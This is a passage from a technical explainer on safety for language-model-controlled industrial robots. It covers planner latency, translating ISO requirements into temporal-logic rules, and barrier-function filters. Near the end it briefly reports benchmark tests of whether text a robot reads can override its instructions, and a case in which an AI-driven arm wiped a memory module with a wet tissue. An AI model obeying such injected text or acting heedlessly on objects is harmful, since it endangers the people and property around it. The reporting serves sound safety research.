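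Paused tests also did not reliably show which model was safest. Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions in the paused world, but Claude Fable 5.1 had the fewest in the moving one. Across all levels of crowding, the average response time ranged from 4.9 s for Claude Sonnet 5 to 40.4 s for Grok 4.6 and a DeepSeek model. Under the example cell's formula, those averages would require distances of 13.6 m and 106 m. The response times include server time at the providers, so the same models might respond faster on dedicated hardware.

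Extra reasoning reduced violations in the pointing tests, but here it made the robot less safe overall. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort above the default, collisions during the robot's own actions fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per run, which suggests somewhat better decisions. But collisions while the model was thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. For Fable, the highest setting increased response time from the default's 5.8 s to 51.9 s, while the distance gained per decision grew only from 1.69 to 1.88 m. An integrator who chooses a reasoning setting from tests on still pictures may therefore choose the wrong one for a cell with people in it.

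Training can compensate for part of a known delay. Xu and colleagues trained a small model on recorded runs with a fixed delay of 3 s before each action. On new maps, it had 2.0 collisions per 100 m of progress, compared with 17.8 for the same model when it was only prompted. The trained model had apparently learned to choose actions that would still be suitable 3 s later. This works much better for pedestrians who keep walking as before than for a worker who suddenly lunges after a dropped tool.

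### The delay a 1.5 m cell could tolerate

Planners are getting faster. ER 2 accepts a continuous stream of video, so it can see a change without waiting for a new request. Hansen and Xu say that it runs four times as fast as much larger models, with similar accuracy at finding moments in video. Running a model on the robot also removes the network delay. Google DeepMind offers Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 for this, but it is an action model, not a planner.

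How fast would be fast enough? If the layout of the example cell guarantees 1.5 m between the arm and the nearest person when the person starts to approach, the formula gives the longest permissible reaction time:

T_r = (1.5 − 0.83)/2.6 ≈ 0.26 s

If the controller and brakes still need their 0.1 s, the model has 0.16 s to receive the image, recognise the person and send the stop command. A slower arm allows more time, but only up to a point:

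| Speed of the arm | Longest total reaction time | Left for the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.26 s | 0.16 s |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.49 s | 0.39 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.63 s | 0.53 s |
| Close to zero | 0.81 s | 0.71 s |

A reaction time of 1 s is too long at any speed, because the person alone covers 1.6 m in that time. ER 2's "sub-second" latency could mean 0.15 s, which would be acceptable at full speed in this cell, or 0.9 s, which would be too long at any speed. If error in the camera-based estimate requires an extra 0.3 m of allowance, the allowable total reaction time at full speed drops to 0.14 s. That leaves 0.04 s for the model, or roughly one frame of ordinary video.

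Smaller models answer faster but tend to be less accurate. Jindal and colleagues found that GPT-5 mini scored 20 percent lower than GPT-5 at identifying the likely injury in a written scenario. In *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, the distance score was 0.46 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.21 for one with 2 billion, and zero for one with 0.8 billion. A model small enough to answer within 0.16 s may therefore need a larger allowance for distance errors, which leaves it less time to answer.

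An integrator can measure the whole delay by moving a dummy along a rail with nobody in the cell. The dummy crosses a marked line at random moments while a high-speed camera records when it crosses and when the arm begins to brake. The trials should include the hours when the network is busiest, and the integrator should use the longest delay measured, plus a margin for longer delays the trials missed. Even 300 trials without a late stop would support only 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100 stops are late.

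*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* adds a separate event monitor so that a stop doesn't have to wait for the planner. The monitor checks the person, the robot and the scene at a high rate and can trigger a stop directly in the robot's controller. It may use a small video model, fixed-rule detectors, or both. Fixed-rule detectors can plausibly react within 0.16 s, and the planner can then take as long as necessary to choose the robot's next action.

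## Converting the standard's text into checkable rules

A language model can help write the rules for a monitor that works without the planner. At design time, the model reads a requirement and proposes a checkable rule, which an engineer reviews. Ordinary software then evaluates the rule while the robot runs, so the model's response time does not matter when a worker walks up to the arm. However, an error in a rule affects every movement until someone corrects it, whereas a planner that misapplies a limit once may get it right the next time.

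### From a sentence to a formula

Many safety requirements concern the order of events. For example, a requirement might be "After a protective stop, the arm must not move until someone presses reset." Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, can express such requirements. An LTL formula is true or false of a sequence of states, such as a log of what the robot did. Besides "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), LTL has operators for time: G means "at every moment", F means "at this or some later moment", and U means "until".

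The reset requirement becomes a formula in five steps:

1. Name the basic statements: *stopped* (the arm has just come to rest after a protective stop), *moving*, and *reset* (someone presses the button).
2. "Must not move" becomes ¬moving.
3. "Until someone presses reset" extends this to ¬moving W reset.
4. "After a protective stop" makes it conditional: stopped → (¬moving W reset).
5. The requirement applies to every stop, so the whole formula is G(stopped → (¬moving W reset)).

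W is the "weak until" operator, which also holds if the reset never comes. The ordinary until, U, would require someone to press the button eventually, so a cell that stayed off after a stop would violate the formula.

Software can check the formula with an automaton, which here needs only two states, "free to move" and "waiting for reset". If the arm moves while the automaton is in the "waiting for reset" state, it has broken the rule. The basic statements in the formula need as much care as the operators. If *reset* is true whenever the button is down, a worker can tape the button down and the arm may restart by itself without violating the formula, so the engineer has to define *reset* as a new press after the stop.

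Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and deadlines. In the example cell, G(d < 1.09 → F[0, 0.4] v = 0) means that whenever a person is closer than 1.09 m, the arm must reach zero speed within 0.4 s, the sum of the reaction and stopping times.

### Safety Chip

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built an early system of this kind for household robots. A person writes the limits in English, and GPT-4 translates each one. It picks out the phrases that refer to objects or places, matches them to names in the robot's database, and translates the remaining sentence pattern. For example, "Don't pick up A before putting B in C" becomes ¬is_grabbed(A) U is_in(B, C). Read literally, this formula also requires the robot to put B in C at some point. Most of the other published "before" examples use the weak until, which doesn't add that requirement.

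An expert in logic then reviews the formulas, and the software combines them into one automaton. The automaton checks each action the planner proposes before the robot carries it out. If an action would break a limit, the software blocks it. A language model then generates an explanation for the planner to use in its next attempt.

The researchers tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks with one to five limits each. One set of limits covered the order in which the robot entered rooms, and the other also covered how it handled objects.

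| How the system used the limits | Safe runs, rooms | Safe runs, objects |
|---|---|---|
| No limits given | 38% | 30% |
| Text in the planner's prompt | 56% | 56% |
| Text reworded by experts | 54% | 62% |
| Safety Chip, formulas not reviewed | 84% | 94% |
| Safety Chip, formulas reviewed | 100% | 100% |

Review also helped the robot complete more tasks. It completed 98 percent of both sets of tasks with reviewed formulas, compared with 76 and 88 percent with unreviewed formulas, because some mistranslated limits prevented it from finishing. On a real Spot robot with more than five limits, the planner that received the limits as text had no safe runs, while all of Safety Chip's runs were safe.

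The planner was a GPT-4 model from June 2023, so the results for text in the prompt are out of date. The perfect scores are also less impressive than they look, because the same reviewed formulas were used to block actions and to define a safe run, and the simulator supplied the exact state of every object. On a real robot, the automaton would receive false information if the camera system misclassified an open fridge as closed.

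One of the worked examples in Yang and colleagues' translation prompt appears to be wrong. It pairs "you can't go to B if you haven't picked up A" with a formula that forbids picking up A before going to B. The researchers know the logic well, but the apparent reversal still reached the published paper.

### SafeGate

Safety Chip's safety limits come from whoever writes the sentences. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) starts from standards instead. Its system, SafeGate, uses hazard categories adapted from ISO 12100 and from ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. The researchers wrote a library of hazard templates by hand, drawing on the standards' framework. The language model does not read the full standards.

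When a user gives a command, a language model lists the hazards that arise from the task, the surroundings and the person being served. It considers physical injury, psychological harm, the robot's limitations, and dangers that remain after the task. The system then matches each hazard to a template, and a fixed program decides what to do. The program rejects the command if a severe hazard cannot be prevented, and asks the user if critical information is missing. If no template fits, it waits for someone to write one. For example, "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom" should prompt a question because the user hasn't said what is in the bottle.

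If the program authorises the command, it compiles the conditions in the matching templates into a contract. For the example cell, a contract could contain:

- Invariants, which must hold in every state: no person is within 1.09 m while the arm moves at 1.0 m/s.
- Guards, which must hold before a particular action: the part weighs less than 10 kg before the gripper lifts it.
- Abort conditions, which halt the robot if they become true: a hand is between the gripper's fingers.

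The planner writes a plan, and a verifier steps through it without moving the robot. The verifier tracks where each object is, which objects are hot or sharp, and how close people are. It checks the plan against the contract using Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. During execution, a monitor checks the guards before each action and the invariants afterwards. These checks are too infrequent to enforce the separation distance, because a worker may come too close during a motion.

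Obi and colleagues compared SafeGate with two general models and with two earlier systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which check commands against constraints. The benchmark had 230 commands, some of them deliberately ambiguous.

| System | Safe commands authorised | Unsafe commands authorised | Ambiguous commands referred back to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
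| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | Cannot ask |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | Cannot ask |

SafeGate separated safe from unsafe commands far better than the other systems. It was weaker on ambiguous commands, where it should have asked for clarification. GPT-4o asked roughly three times as often, but it also delayed nearly half of the safe commands. The benchmark tested only the decision to accept a command. The researchers tested the contracts, the solver and the monitor on a real robot but reported only qualitative results, so the benchmark percentages are not evidence that the checkable rules were correct.

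### A safety agent based on ISO 13849-1

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture*, apply a language model to an industrial standard directly. Their prompt gives the model the role of a "Senior Functional Safety Expert", specifies ISO 13849-1, describes the setting in which people and the robot work, and adds criteria for verifying the answer. A program then extracts four variables from the answer:

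- v_max, the maximum relative speed of the person and the robot
- T_stop, the total signal delay
- d_brake, the robot's maximum braking distance
- diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect

From the first three, the program builds a rule for the current distance d between person and robot:

d ≥ v_max·T_stop + 1.5·d_brake

The researchers added the factor of 1.5 to the algorithm as a safety margin. The algorithm also checks the answer against Category 3, an ISO 13849-1 architecture in which no single fault may disable the safety function, and aborts if the answer does not fit. The researchers call the process semi-automated and expect engineers to verify the rules.

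The language model has no part in running the robot. At run time, two identical boards, each with a Rockchip RK3588 processor, protect people. Each board detects people in camera images with its own copy of a small neural network, converts their positions into distances from the robot, and signals the robot to stop, slow down or continue. The boards exchange regular status signals and monitor each other's supply voltage, so that one can keep protecting people while the other restarts, which takes about 40 s.

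In fault tests, the system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 ms and a power drop in 38 ms. Detecting a sensor fault took 2 s because the researchers had set a long threshold to avoid false alarms. The second board protects against hardware faults more than recognition errors, since two copies of the same network will probably miss the same half-hidden worker. The experiments measured delays and fault detection, but not how often the system failed to detect a person.

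Over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, the delay from camera to safety output averaged 35 to 40 ms, and the longest was 57.66 ms. A cycle could take longer, because the longest times for the individual steps in the same scene add up to 75.66 ms. The robot's controller and brakes then need more time to respond.

Huang and colleagues present the hardware as a practical path toward Category 3 and performance level d, but say they do not claim full certification.

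### Testing the agent's rule in the example cell

In the example cell, the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the arm moves at 1.0 m/s, so v_max is 2.6 m/s. With the longest measured delay and the cell's braking distance of 0.15 m, the agent's rule gives

2.6 × 0.05766 + 1.5 × 0.15 = 0.150 + 0.225 = 0.375 m

With the same delay as the reaction time and no allowances for intrusion or position errors, the standard's separation formula gives

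1.6 × (0.05766 + 0.3) + 1.0 × 0.05766 + 0.15 = 0.572 + 0.058 + 0.150 = 0.780 m

The agent's rule therefore requires less than half the distance. Both figures are based on a total reaction time of 57.66 ms, which is an underestimate because it leaves out the robot's controller. With the cell's original 0.1 s, the distances are 0.485 m and 0.89 m, and the difference is still 0.405 m.

The difference arises because the person keeps walking while the arm brakes. They cover 0.48 m in 0.3 s, and the rule has no term for this movement. The extra half of the braking distance makes up only 0.075 m of it. If a worker crossed the 0.375 m line at walking speed, the arm would still be moving at about 0.7 m/s on contact.

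The same problem occurs at other ordinary speeds. Under constant deceleration, the braking distance is half of v_r·T_s, so the extra half of that distance is a quarter of v_r·T_s. This covers the person's movement, v_h·T_s, only if the arm moves at least four times as fast as the person, which means at least 6.4 m/s for someone walking at 1.6 m/s.

The result depends on what T_stop means. Huang and colleagues define it as the delay from the camera to the safety output and account for braking in the separate margin. An engineer who included the 0.3 s of braking in T_stop would get 1.15 m from the same formula, which is longer than the standard's 0.78 m. The prototype's stop zone is also a preset distance, which an integrator could set larger than the rule requires.

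ISO 13849-1 concerns the reliability of control systems and almost certainly contains no distance rule. The agent's rule must then have come from the researchers or from the model's general knowledge. The researchers label the model's step "knowledge-based reasoning" in their algorithm. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which they cite, has a formula that does include the person's movement during braking and gives 0.78 m for the same inputs.

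The standard provides a formula for this requirement that an engineer can program in a few lines, so the integrator did not need a language model. A model is more useful for requirements that are written only as sentences, such as the one about the reset button.

### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Software can evaluate a formal rule exactly and still enforce the wrong requirement. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, a 2025 paper on aerospace requirements, uses the term "silent failures" for formulas that have valid syntax but the wrong meaning.

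In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 requirements from real specification documents, five times each. GPT-5.2 was right on the first attempt 83 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 81 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 75 percent. The most common error was leaving out part of the requirement. Newer models probably do better.

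The models did worst on a short requirement that allowed manual override except under two conditions, where on average 17 percent of first attempts were right. Many of the formulas permitted the override when neither condition applied but did not forbid it when one did. The same mistake could occur with "The arm may move at full speed except when a person is within 1.09 m." A model might translate this as G(d ≥ 1.09 → full speed permitted). An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so this formula stays true even if the arm moves at full speed toward a worker 0.3 m away. The correct version is G(d < 1.09 → ¬full speed).

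Automatic checks catch only some of these errors. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) checked whether each formula was grammatical, whether it could ever be true and whether it could ever be false. These checks caught 28.4 percent of its translator's errors. The other 71.6 percent were well-formed formulas that had the wrong meaning. In a sample of 100 such formulas, 41 applied an operator to the wrong part of the sentence, and 28 confused operators such as "until" and "weak until". The translator was a small model that matched the reference formula in only 27.8 percent of cases, so a stronger model may make a different mix of errors. But the agent's distance rule would also pass these checks, since it is true at some distances and false at others.

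Translation errors also affect safety at run time. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a model to turn laboratory safety rules into monitors for robots. In 23.1 percent of cases involving rules from unfamiliar sources, it reproduced the exact condition to be checked. In simulation, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5 percent with monitors based on the untrained model's translations and 23.8 percent with monitors based on those of the best trained version.

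Sometimes the English is ambiguous. "Stop the arm if a person is near and the gripper is closed or holds a tool" could mean that the arm should stop whenever the gripper holds a tool, or only when a person is also near. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could list every valid reading of five ambiguous sentences. ChatGPT found all the readings for three of the sentences, and 3 of the 14 formulas it produced matched no valid reading. The main failure was attaching a condition to the wrong point in time.

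### Catching a wrong rule

Expert review made a large difference in the Safety Chip experiments, and checking a formula is easier than writing one, but the reviewer has to understand both the logic and the hazard. A logician would find no fault with the agent's distance rule, while a safety engineer who knows the separation formula would probably notice that the rule omits movement. Because many safety engineers do not read temporal logic, *Co-Simulation of Human-Robot Collaboration* (Askarpour, Rossi and Tiryakiler, 2020) connects a formal model of a shared workspace to a 3D simulator that displays the dangerous situations. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend a tool that draws a formula as a timeline.

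A reviewer can use test cases with known answers to check a rule without reading its formula. For the distance rule, an engineer can work out a few cases by hand from the standard and compare them with the rule's output. The distances below use a reaction time of 0.1 s and leave out the allowances for intrusion and position errors.

| Case | Standard | Agent's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Person at 1.6 m/s, arm at 1.0 m/s | 0.89 m | 0.49 m |
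| Person at 1.6 m/s, arm at 0.5 m/s | 0.49 m | 0.27 m |
| Person at 1.6 m/s, arm at 1.0 m/s with 10 kg | 1.10 m | 0.56 m |
| Person standing still, arm at 1.0 m/s | 0.25 m | 0.33 m |

The rule fails the first three cases but passes the last, so an engineer who tested it only with a stationary dummy would have approved it. The cases must vary every quantity in the standard's formula, including those the rule omits. For a rule about the order of events, the test cases are short logs. The reset rule should reject a log in which the arm restarts without a reset or with the button taped down, and accept one in which the cell stays off all night.

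Back-translation uses a second model to turn the formula back into English, so that a person or another model can compare the result with the original sentence. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on formulas from GPT-5.2, 48 percent of which differed from the reference answers. Some of these mismatches were not clear errors, because the benchmark gives conflicting answers for 114 of its instructions. Given one right and one wrong STL formula, back-translation ranked the wrong one as more suspicious about 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Translating each sentence five times and also counting disagreements raised this to 71 percent. When all five translations agreed, they were still wrong 37.5 percent of the time.

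Wang and colleagues use the combined score to decide which formulas to accept automatically. When they allowed at most 10 percent of all formulas to be both accepted and wrong, the system accepted about 35 percent of the STL formulas, so up to about 29 percent of the accepted ones could be wrong. This is far too many for a safety function, but the score could help an engineer decide which formulas to review first. An engineer using back-translation would also have missed the fault in the agent's rule if they had compared the result only with the researchers' own description, which leaves out the same movement. The engineer therefore has to compare the result with the clause in the standard.

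A trace from clause to rule makes that comparison systematic. The tool nl2spec, which Newcomb and Ochoa describe, has the model list which fragment of a sentence each part of the formula came from, so that a user can correct one fragment without rewriting the rest. For the separation distance, the engineer can start from the terms in Annex L:

| Term in the standard | Example cell | Matching part of the agent's rule |
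|---|---|---|
| Person's movement before the arm brakes | 0.16 m | v_max·T_stop |
| Person's movement while the arm brakes | 0.48 m | None |
| Arm's movement before it brakes | 0.10 m | v_max·T_stop |
| Arm's movement while it brakes | 0.15 m | d_brake |
| Intrusion and position errors | 0.20 m | None |

The two terms without a match make up 0.68 m of the cell's 1.09 m, and the extra 0.5·d_brake covers only 0.075 m of that. The engineer should also trace in the other direction, from each part of the rule to a clause. The factor of 1.5 has no source in Annex L, so someone would have to justify it separately. Recording the edition along with the clause lets the engineer find the rules to recheck when ISO revises the standard.

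## Enforcing the limits outside the model

After checking a rule against the standard, an engineer still has to decide what will enforce it. The strongest safeguards work below the planner and the action model, so the arm keeps to the limit even if both models give wrong outputs. Safeguards that rely more on cameras and learned models can recognise more kinds of hazard but guarantee less.

### Limits in the robot's own controller

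Arms for collaborative applications usually have safety functions in their own controllers. According to Universal Robots' *Safety FAQ*, the company's arms can limit the speed and force of the tool and the elbow, the position and speed of each joint, and the momentum of the whole arm. The integrator can also define up to eight planes that confine the arm to part of the cell. The testing organisation TÜV Rheinland has certified all these functions at performance level d with a Category 3 architecture, which here means two independent channels that monitor each other.

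If an action model in the example cell commands 2 m/s, the safety system stops the arm once the tool exceeds its speed limit, regardless of the prompt or the reason for the command. Because the stop begins only after the tool has exceeded the limit, the integrator should set the limit somewhat below the speed that the contact or separation formula permits.

DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, says power and force limiting usually needs three kinds of monitoring: force or torque, speed, and position. Force monitoring reacts only once contact has begun, so it also needs a speed limit. Position monitoring lets the integrator set different limits for different areas. In the example cell, 0.58 m/s could apply where the arm might touch a chest and 0.15 m/s near the bench, where it could pin a hand.

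Universal Robots also offers limits on stopping time and stopping distance, which are useful for separation monitoring. The cell's 1.09 m distance assumes that the arm stops within 0.3 s and 0.15 m. If the integrator enters both figures as limits, the controller ensures that the arm can stop within them. With 10 kg in the gripper and weaker braking, the arm would have to stay below about 0.75 m/s, and 1.09 m would still be enough. This works only if the controller has the correct payload.

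None of these functions detects people. For separation monitoring, the integrator has to connect an external device, such as a laser scanner, to the controller's safety inputs. Universal Robots' arms have two sets of limits, Normal and Reduced, and a signal from the scanner can switch between them. If the tool speed limit is 1.0 m/s in Normal mode and 0.5 m/s in Reduced mode, the scanner's inner field, which stops the arm, has to detect a person 0.69 m from the arm, the separation distance at 0.5 m/s. The outer field, which slows the arm, has to detect a person at about 1.30 m, because the person and the arm move 0.61 m closer together in the 0.25 s the arm takes to react and slow down.

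The integrator still has to make the tool safe. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, the robot's safety system does not protect the end effector (the gripper or other tool at the end of the arm). A gripper could therefore crush a finger while the arm stays within all its limits. DGUV notes that force monitoring also controls the pressure on the skin only if the integrator has accounted for the edges of the contact surfaces.

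The controller enforces the limits it is given even if they are wrong, so the planner must not be able to change them. Universal Robots says the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 requires manufacturers to prevent unauthorised access to configuration data if a cyber threat could make the robot unsafe. Only one source may command the arm at a time, and on the company's robots a person with the teach pendant (the handheld control panel) will always be able to take control back from external software such as a planner. The company's current certificates refer to the 2011 edition, and it plans to certify to the 2025 edition in January 2027.

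### A learned controller on a production line

*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined learned control with conventional limits in a working factory. At the robot maker Neuromeka's plant in Pohang, South Korea, two arms picked up electric motors, inserted three cables into each and soldered them. They produced 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence, while workers walked up to load parts and remove finished motors. Of the 324 cable operations, 322 succeeded.

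Neural networks controlled only the steps in which the parts varied, such as guiding a bent cable into a hole. A fixed program set the order of the steps, and the arms repeated pre-taught motions for the other steps. No language model commanded the arms. For comparison, the researchers trained the action model π0.5 on the same tasks. It could not transfer to a hole that was missing from its training data. Changing its language prompt did not change its behaviour, so a speed limit written in the prompt would probably have had little effect.

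A laser sensor and another neural network monitored the area for people. Ten times a second, the network estimated which parts of the surrounding space were occupied by something other than the robot. The arms stopped if an object was in the stop zone and slowed to 70 percent of normal speed if one was in the slow-down zone, which extended 0.3 to 0.6 m beyond the table. A conventional controller enforced the joint speed limits, and the robot's collision detection could stop it on contact.

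Using recordings from the production of ten motors, Kim and colleagues estimated that the monitor added 9 percent to production time. A simpler rule, which stopped the arms whenever the sensor detected anything within 0.2 m of the table, would have added 23 percent.

The researchers call the monitor a research prototype, not a certified safety system. They trained its network on simulated boxes standing in for people and on about seven minutes of real recordings with nobody present. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s crosses 0.3 m in under 0.2 s, which leaves time for one or two readings. The production figures don't show how often the network would miss a person. The researchers also give no performance level for the speed limits or the collision detection, so the factory run is better evidence for the layered design than for any single layer.

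Their analysis of contact also has a gap. At the reduced speed, one arm had 0.295 J of kinetic energy, which was below the limits they used for the hand (0.49 J) and the chest (1.60 J) but 2.7 times the limit for the face (0.11 J). They consider contact with the face unlikely because the arms work between 0.9 and 1.2 m above the floor, but a worker who bends down to pick something up could have their face at that height. Slowing the arms to 43 percent of normal speed would have met the face limit as well, and required only a settings change. The energy limits also assume blunt contact, but one arm held a soldering iron.

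### A control barrier function in one dimension

With fixed zones, the arm switches from one speed to another when someone crosses a boundary. A control barrier function reduces the speed smoothly instead. The engineer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the situation is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The controller then allows only motions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ (gamma) is a positive constant. While h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all. If the arm starts in a safe state and every motion satisfies the inequality, h never becomes negative.

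Suppose an arm moves in a straight line toward a person who stands still, and has to stay at least 0.20 m away. If d is the distance between them, h = d − 0.20. The arm's speed v reduces the distance, so dh/dt = −v, and the inequality becomes

v ≤ γ(d − 0.20)

With a normal speed of 1.0 m/s, the arm could move at these speeds:

| Distance to the person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
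| 0.70 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.25 m/s | 0.5 m/s | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.1 m/s | 0.2 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hardest braking needed | 1 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

A larger γ lets the arm keep its speed for longer but requires harder braking. The arm in the example cell brakes at about 3.3 m/s², so it could not brake as hard as the last column requires. It would overshoot the limit even though the inequality is mathematically correct.

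If the person walks toward the arm, the permitted speed falls by their walking speed. With γ = 2 and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s, the arm may move at 0.4 m/s when the two are 1.20 m apart and must stand still at 1.00 m. At 0.80 m the permitted speed is −0.4 m/s, so the arm must back away.

Such a filter compares the motion an action model requests with the permitted ones. In one dimension, it passes on the requested speed or the limit, whichever is lower. A real arm can move in many directions, so a solver looks for the permitted motion closest to the requested one. A request that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged.

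### Separation monitoring as a barrier

Parma and colleagues turned the separation requirement of ISO 10218 into a barrier function. Their h is the smallest distance between the arm and the person that would occur if the arm began an emergency stop now, minus a fixed margin of 0.25 m. They predict this distance by assuming that the arm keeps its speed for the reaction time of 0.15 s and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², while the person continues with their measured speed and acceleration. Someone who is slowing down or turning away therefore slows the arm less than someone walking straight at it. Because h already includes the braking, γ can be much larger than in the one-dimensional example, and they used 9.65.

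A simulation of just over four hours compared three controllers using the same recorded human movements. The first followed the classical speed limit, which can slow or stop the arm but never moves it off its path. The second used the barrier function and let the arm dodge freely. The third also used the barrier function, but kept the arm close to its planned path and slowed it where necessary.

| Controller | Laps completed | Waypoints reached | Average share of planned speed |
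|---|---|---|---|
| Classical speed limit | 41 | 100% | 15% |
| Barrier function, free to dodge | 994 | 62.9% | Not applicable |
| Barrier function, close to the path | 789 | 92.9% | 81% |

The arm that dodged freely was the fastest, but it missed more than a third of its waypoints and swung into the operator's workspace. Staying close to the path is clearly better for a factory. The classical limit did so badly partly because it assumes that people approach at a constant speed, which Parma and colleagues list as 1.6 m/s. Under that assumption, even a worker who stands at a bench all day slows the arm. The gain in productivity therefore depends on reliable measurements of how people move.

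In tests on a real UR10e arm, when the person moved quickly toward the robot, the predicted distance between them sometimes fell below the minimum while the arm was still moving toward the person. The arm was already braking or starting to retreat, but it could not reverse at once. Parma and colleagues conclude that the framework mathematically guarantees safety, but this holds only while the person moves as predicted and the arm can accelerate fast enough. They suggest a larger margin, which would make the robot somewhat slower.

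### Filtering an action model's output

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, placed a barrier function directly behind an action model. Their system, AEGIS, needs no retraining of the model and works in four steps:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction, looks at the scene and names the one object most likely to get in the way.
2. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply points on its surface.
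3. A program fits an ellipsoid around the object and another around the gripper.
4. At each step of the motion, the filter changes the action model's command only as much as necessary to keep the two ellipsoids apart.

The researchers added obstacles to 16 simulated tasks and ran 1,600 trials, with π0.5 as the action model. In one set of tests the gripper could only change its position, and in the other it could also rotate.

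| Controller | Runs without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, position only | 18.7% | 50.9% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, position only | 77.9% | 68.1% |
| π0.5, position and rotation | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with AEGIS, position and rotation | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The filter made the robot more successful as well as safer, because the arm no longer knocked over objects that then blocked its way. The longest tasks were an exception, with the share completed falling from 54.3 to 46.3 percent when rotation was allowed. Hu and colleagues explain that avoiding an obstacle can take the arm into positions that were rare in the action model's training, and the model may behave erratically in those positions.

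A proof shows that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle if the vision-language model names the right object and the ellipsoid fully encloses it, but the arm still collided in 22 to 31 percent of runs. The model sometimes chose the wrong object, or the detector located the object inaccurately. To remove stray measurements, the software also discards the 20 percent of points farthest from the object's centre, which can cut off part of the object. The filter protects only the gripper, so the arm's other links can still hit something.

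AEGIS enforces its limit whatever the action model outputs, but it depends on another model to choose which obstacle to avoid. Hu and colleagues tested it with household objects, not people, and left fast-moving obstacles to future work. As tested, it could keep the example arm's gripper away from a stack of housings, but it could not replace a scanner when a worker approaches.

### Why these filters are not safety-rated

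A proof about a barrier function assumes the person's position is known and shows that the command is safe. The proofs for both filters therefore leave out much of the chain from sensor to motor supply that a performance level covers.

The camera is the first weak point. If the tracking software misses a worker who is half hidden behind a pallet, the filter calculates h as if nobody were there. The inequality still holds, so the filter lets the arm run at full speed. Parma and colleagues tracked people with a stereo camera and double-checked their positions with a radar-camera sensor, but nobody has established how often this combination fails to detect someone.

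The computer can also fail. The solver was a Python program running on a desktop processor, with 2 ms to find each command. It missed that deadline in 0.0004 percent of cycles, or about once every eight minutes, and the arm then repeated its previous command. A single repeat matters little, since the arm moves only 2 mm in 2 ms at 1.0 m/s. A frozen computer is more serious, and the published design has no second channel to detect the freeze and cut the power. The certified controller on a Universal Robots arm has two channels for such faults.

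Better sensors are becoming available. Parma and colleagues cite IEC TS 61496-4-3, a 2022 specification for vision-based protective devices, and report that manufacturers have begun to offer certified tracking of people. An integrator who bought such a sensor would still need safety-rated hardware and software for the calculation.

Until then, an integrator can run the filter on an ordinary computer, with a scanner and a safety controller as a backup. The filter slows the arm early, so the safety controller rarely has to stop it, and the scanner still triggers a stop if the filter fails. The arm is somewhat less productive than in the simulation because the scanner's fields still have to follow the standard's formula.

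### Hazards that no number describes

Suppose a worker asks the example arm to move an open cup of coolant to the other end of the bench, and the arm carries it over a power strip. If the arm keeps its distance from everyone and stays below its speed limit, neither the scanner nor the speed limit will stop it. This is a semantic hazard, a danger that comes from what objects are or mean rather than from speed, force or distance. Recognising it requires some understanding of the scene, which gives language models an advantage over fixed software.

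Zhu and colleagues measured how often planners cause harm of this kind. Their benchmark, RoboRisk, has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm, with props and a mannequin. Some requests are unsafe in themselves, such as putting a phone into a bowl of water. Others are acceptable if the robot takes a different route, as with the coolant. In some tasks a hazard appears halfway through, such as a hand reaching into a basket as the arm brings a knife. In others the robot has to remember an allergy that the user mentioned earlier. The remaining tasks test whether text that a robot reads while it works can override its instructions, a weakness that *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) also found.

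An innocent request can be dangerous in some scenes. In a single trial on a real arm, Sun and Zhang asked GPT-6 Astra to wipe a green object. The object was a bare memory module, but the robot still wiped it with a visibly wet tissue.

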